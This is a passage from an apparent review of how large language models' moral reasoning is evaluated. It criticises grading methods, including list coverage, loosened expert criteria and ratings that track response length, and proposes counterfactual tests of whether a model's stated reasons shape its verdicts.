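If each item has a probability $q$ = 0.08 of matching a given criterion, a list of ten items covers 57% of the criteria on average, and a list of 25 covers 88%. General items such as "considers everyone affected" would match criteria in almost any dilemma. A simple check would be to take the list a model wrote for one dilemma and score it against the experts' criteria for another. If the list still covered 60% of the criteria, only the remaining 25 or so percentage points of its original score would reflect attention to the particular case.

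The grader also applied different standards to lists and open answers. It checked whether a list included the point behind each criterion, but whether an open answer fulfilled the criterion. For example, if a criterion requires an explanation of how trust affects the decision, a list that includes "considers trust" might pass, while an open answer that only mentions trust would fail.

#### Were the experts' criteria too strict?

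Zhu and Lazar's second argument doesn't depend on lists. The benchmark's instructions required criteria that most good responses would meet, but many of the experts' criteria demanded a particular line of argument or combined several demands. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 44% of the criteria to be more general. The average score of 13 models on their original open answers then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

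Some of the original criteria were probably too narrow, but making criteria easier to meet will raise scores whether or not the reasoning is good. Under the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2. Zhu and Lazar take the higher scores as evidence that models can weigh considerations against each other, but criteria that nearly every model meets can't show which models do this well. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also among the models scored.

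They also report that the models' lists contained 2.26 times as many unique considerations as the experts' lists. Most of the extra considerations were about how to present an analysis, such as framing the dilemma in a balanced way or suggesting practical steps. In the categories for consequences, duties and the obligations of particular roles, the models had 1,448 unique considerations and the experts had 1,330.

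There is still no human result to compare with the models' open answers. Zhu and Lazar point out that a score of 60% might be better or worse than a person would score when responding in writing to the same dilemma.

### Graders that reward explanation

Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models*, had GPT-4o rate the responses of seven models from 0 to 100 on analytic quality, breadth, depth of explanation, consistency and decisiveness. They also compared chat models with reasoning models, and concluded that reasoning greatly improves ethical logic. In two of these comparisons, they list the length of each response next to its rating:

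| Model | Words | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 529 | 65.5 |
| OpenAI o1 | 1,512 | 89.0 |
| OpenAI's deep research system | 9,765 | 98.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat model) | 1,139 | 94.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 1,163 | 93.2 |

OpenAI's newer systems wrote more and received higher ratings. The two DeepSeek models wrote responses of almost equal length, and the reasoning model did no better than the chat model. The researchers recognise that the ratings depend on how much detail a model provides, and that a model that writes briefly may be rated low without being worse at ethics. Controlling for word count did not significantly change the ranking of the seven main models, so length can't explain all the differences in ratings. But among those seven, the models with a reported word count wrote between 1,800 and 2,500 words, a much narrower range than from GPT-4 to deep research.

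A rating that includes depth of explanation can't fairly compare direct answers with reasoned ones. A correct one-word verdict gets a low mark for depth, so adding text raises the rating even if the verdict stays the same or gets worse. Suppose a grader adds 8 points each time the length doubles. A response that grows from 500 to 2,000 words then gains 16 points even if its argument is no better. The comparison is fairer if the grader sees only the verdicts. To compare the arguments, the evaluator could ask both models for explanations of the same length, though Samway and colleagues' results suggest that explanations written after a choice will contain somewhat different reasons from those written before it.

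Graders can build in other preferences too. Huang, Kwak and An created a consistency score that falls when a chain of reasoning switches moral theories. The score had a correlation of 0.96 with a language model's ratings of coherence, but the researchers had shown that model the theory labels and told it to give low ratings to chains that switched. They accept that the high correlation does not independently validate their score. Human annotators, who didn't see the labels, gave chains that switched the same average rating as chains that didn't, about 81 out of 100.

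### Performance and competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) questions what any of these scores can establish. In Zhu and Lazar's summary of the article, current evaluations show at most moral performance and don't yet establish moral competence, which requires producing acceptable outputs for appropriate reasons.

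The reason behind a model's judgement matters most in cases that nobody has tested. A model might condemn a lie because it recognises the harm, because it has seen a similar story with the same verdict, or because "lie" usually occurs near words of disapproval. All three would produce the same answer to a familiar question, but only a model that responds to the harm is likely to judge correctly when a lie protects someone from a violent attacker.

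Snoswell and colleagues add that understanding moral reasons and acting on them are separate abilities, and argue that models are much better at understanding. They also note that evaluations usually give the model a short scenario containing the relevant facts. Of the 69 papers they reviewed, only one required the model to find those facts in a stream of unfiltered information. A model could write an excellent analysis of a prepared dilemma and still fail to notice the same problem while booking someone's travel or sorting their email.

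Zhu and Lazar reply that better questions and better criteria reveal abilities that earlier tests missed. Lazar also co-wrote the review by Snoswell and colleagues, and the two positions are compatible, because a model may know far more about moral considerations than its ordinary answers show and still not use that knowledge when it acts. Zhu and Lazar say that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

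Another reply is that nobody can directly observe a person's reasons for a judgement either. People infer those reasons from how someone judges many different cases, and evaluators can do the same with models. Kasat and colleagues propose pairs of dilemmas in which the most high-minded language points to the wrong action, so a model relying on language alone would choose it.

Written reasoning can help with such tests by giving the evaluator something specific to vary. Suppose a model accepts the haircut lie and writes that honesty would have been pointless because the haircut could not be undone. The evaluator can change the story so that the salon offers a free correction that afternoon. If the stated reason affected the verdict, the model should now be less likely to accept the lie. Its verdict should not change if the evaluator only renames the salon. One unchanged verdict after the stated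 reason is reversed proves little, since other reasons may have been enough to support it. But if, over 100 stories, reversing the stated reason changed 60 verdicts and altering an irrelevant detail changed 8, that would be good evidence that the stated reasons affected the verdicts.
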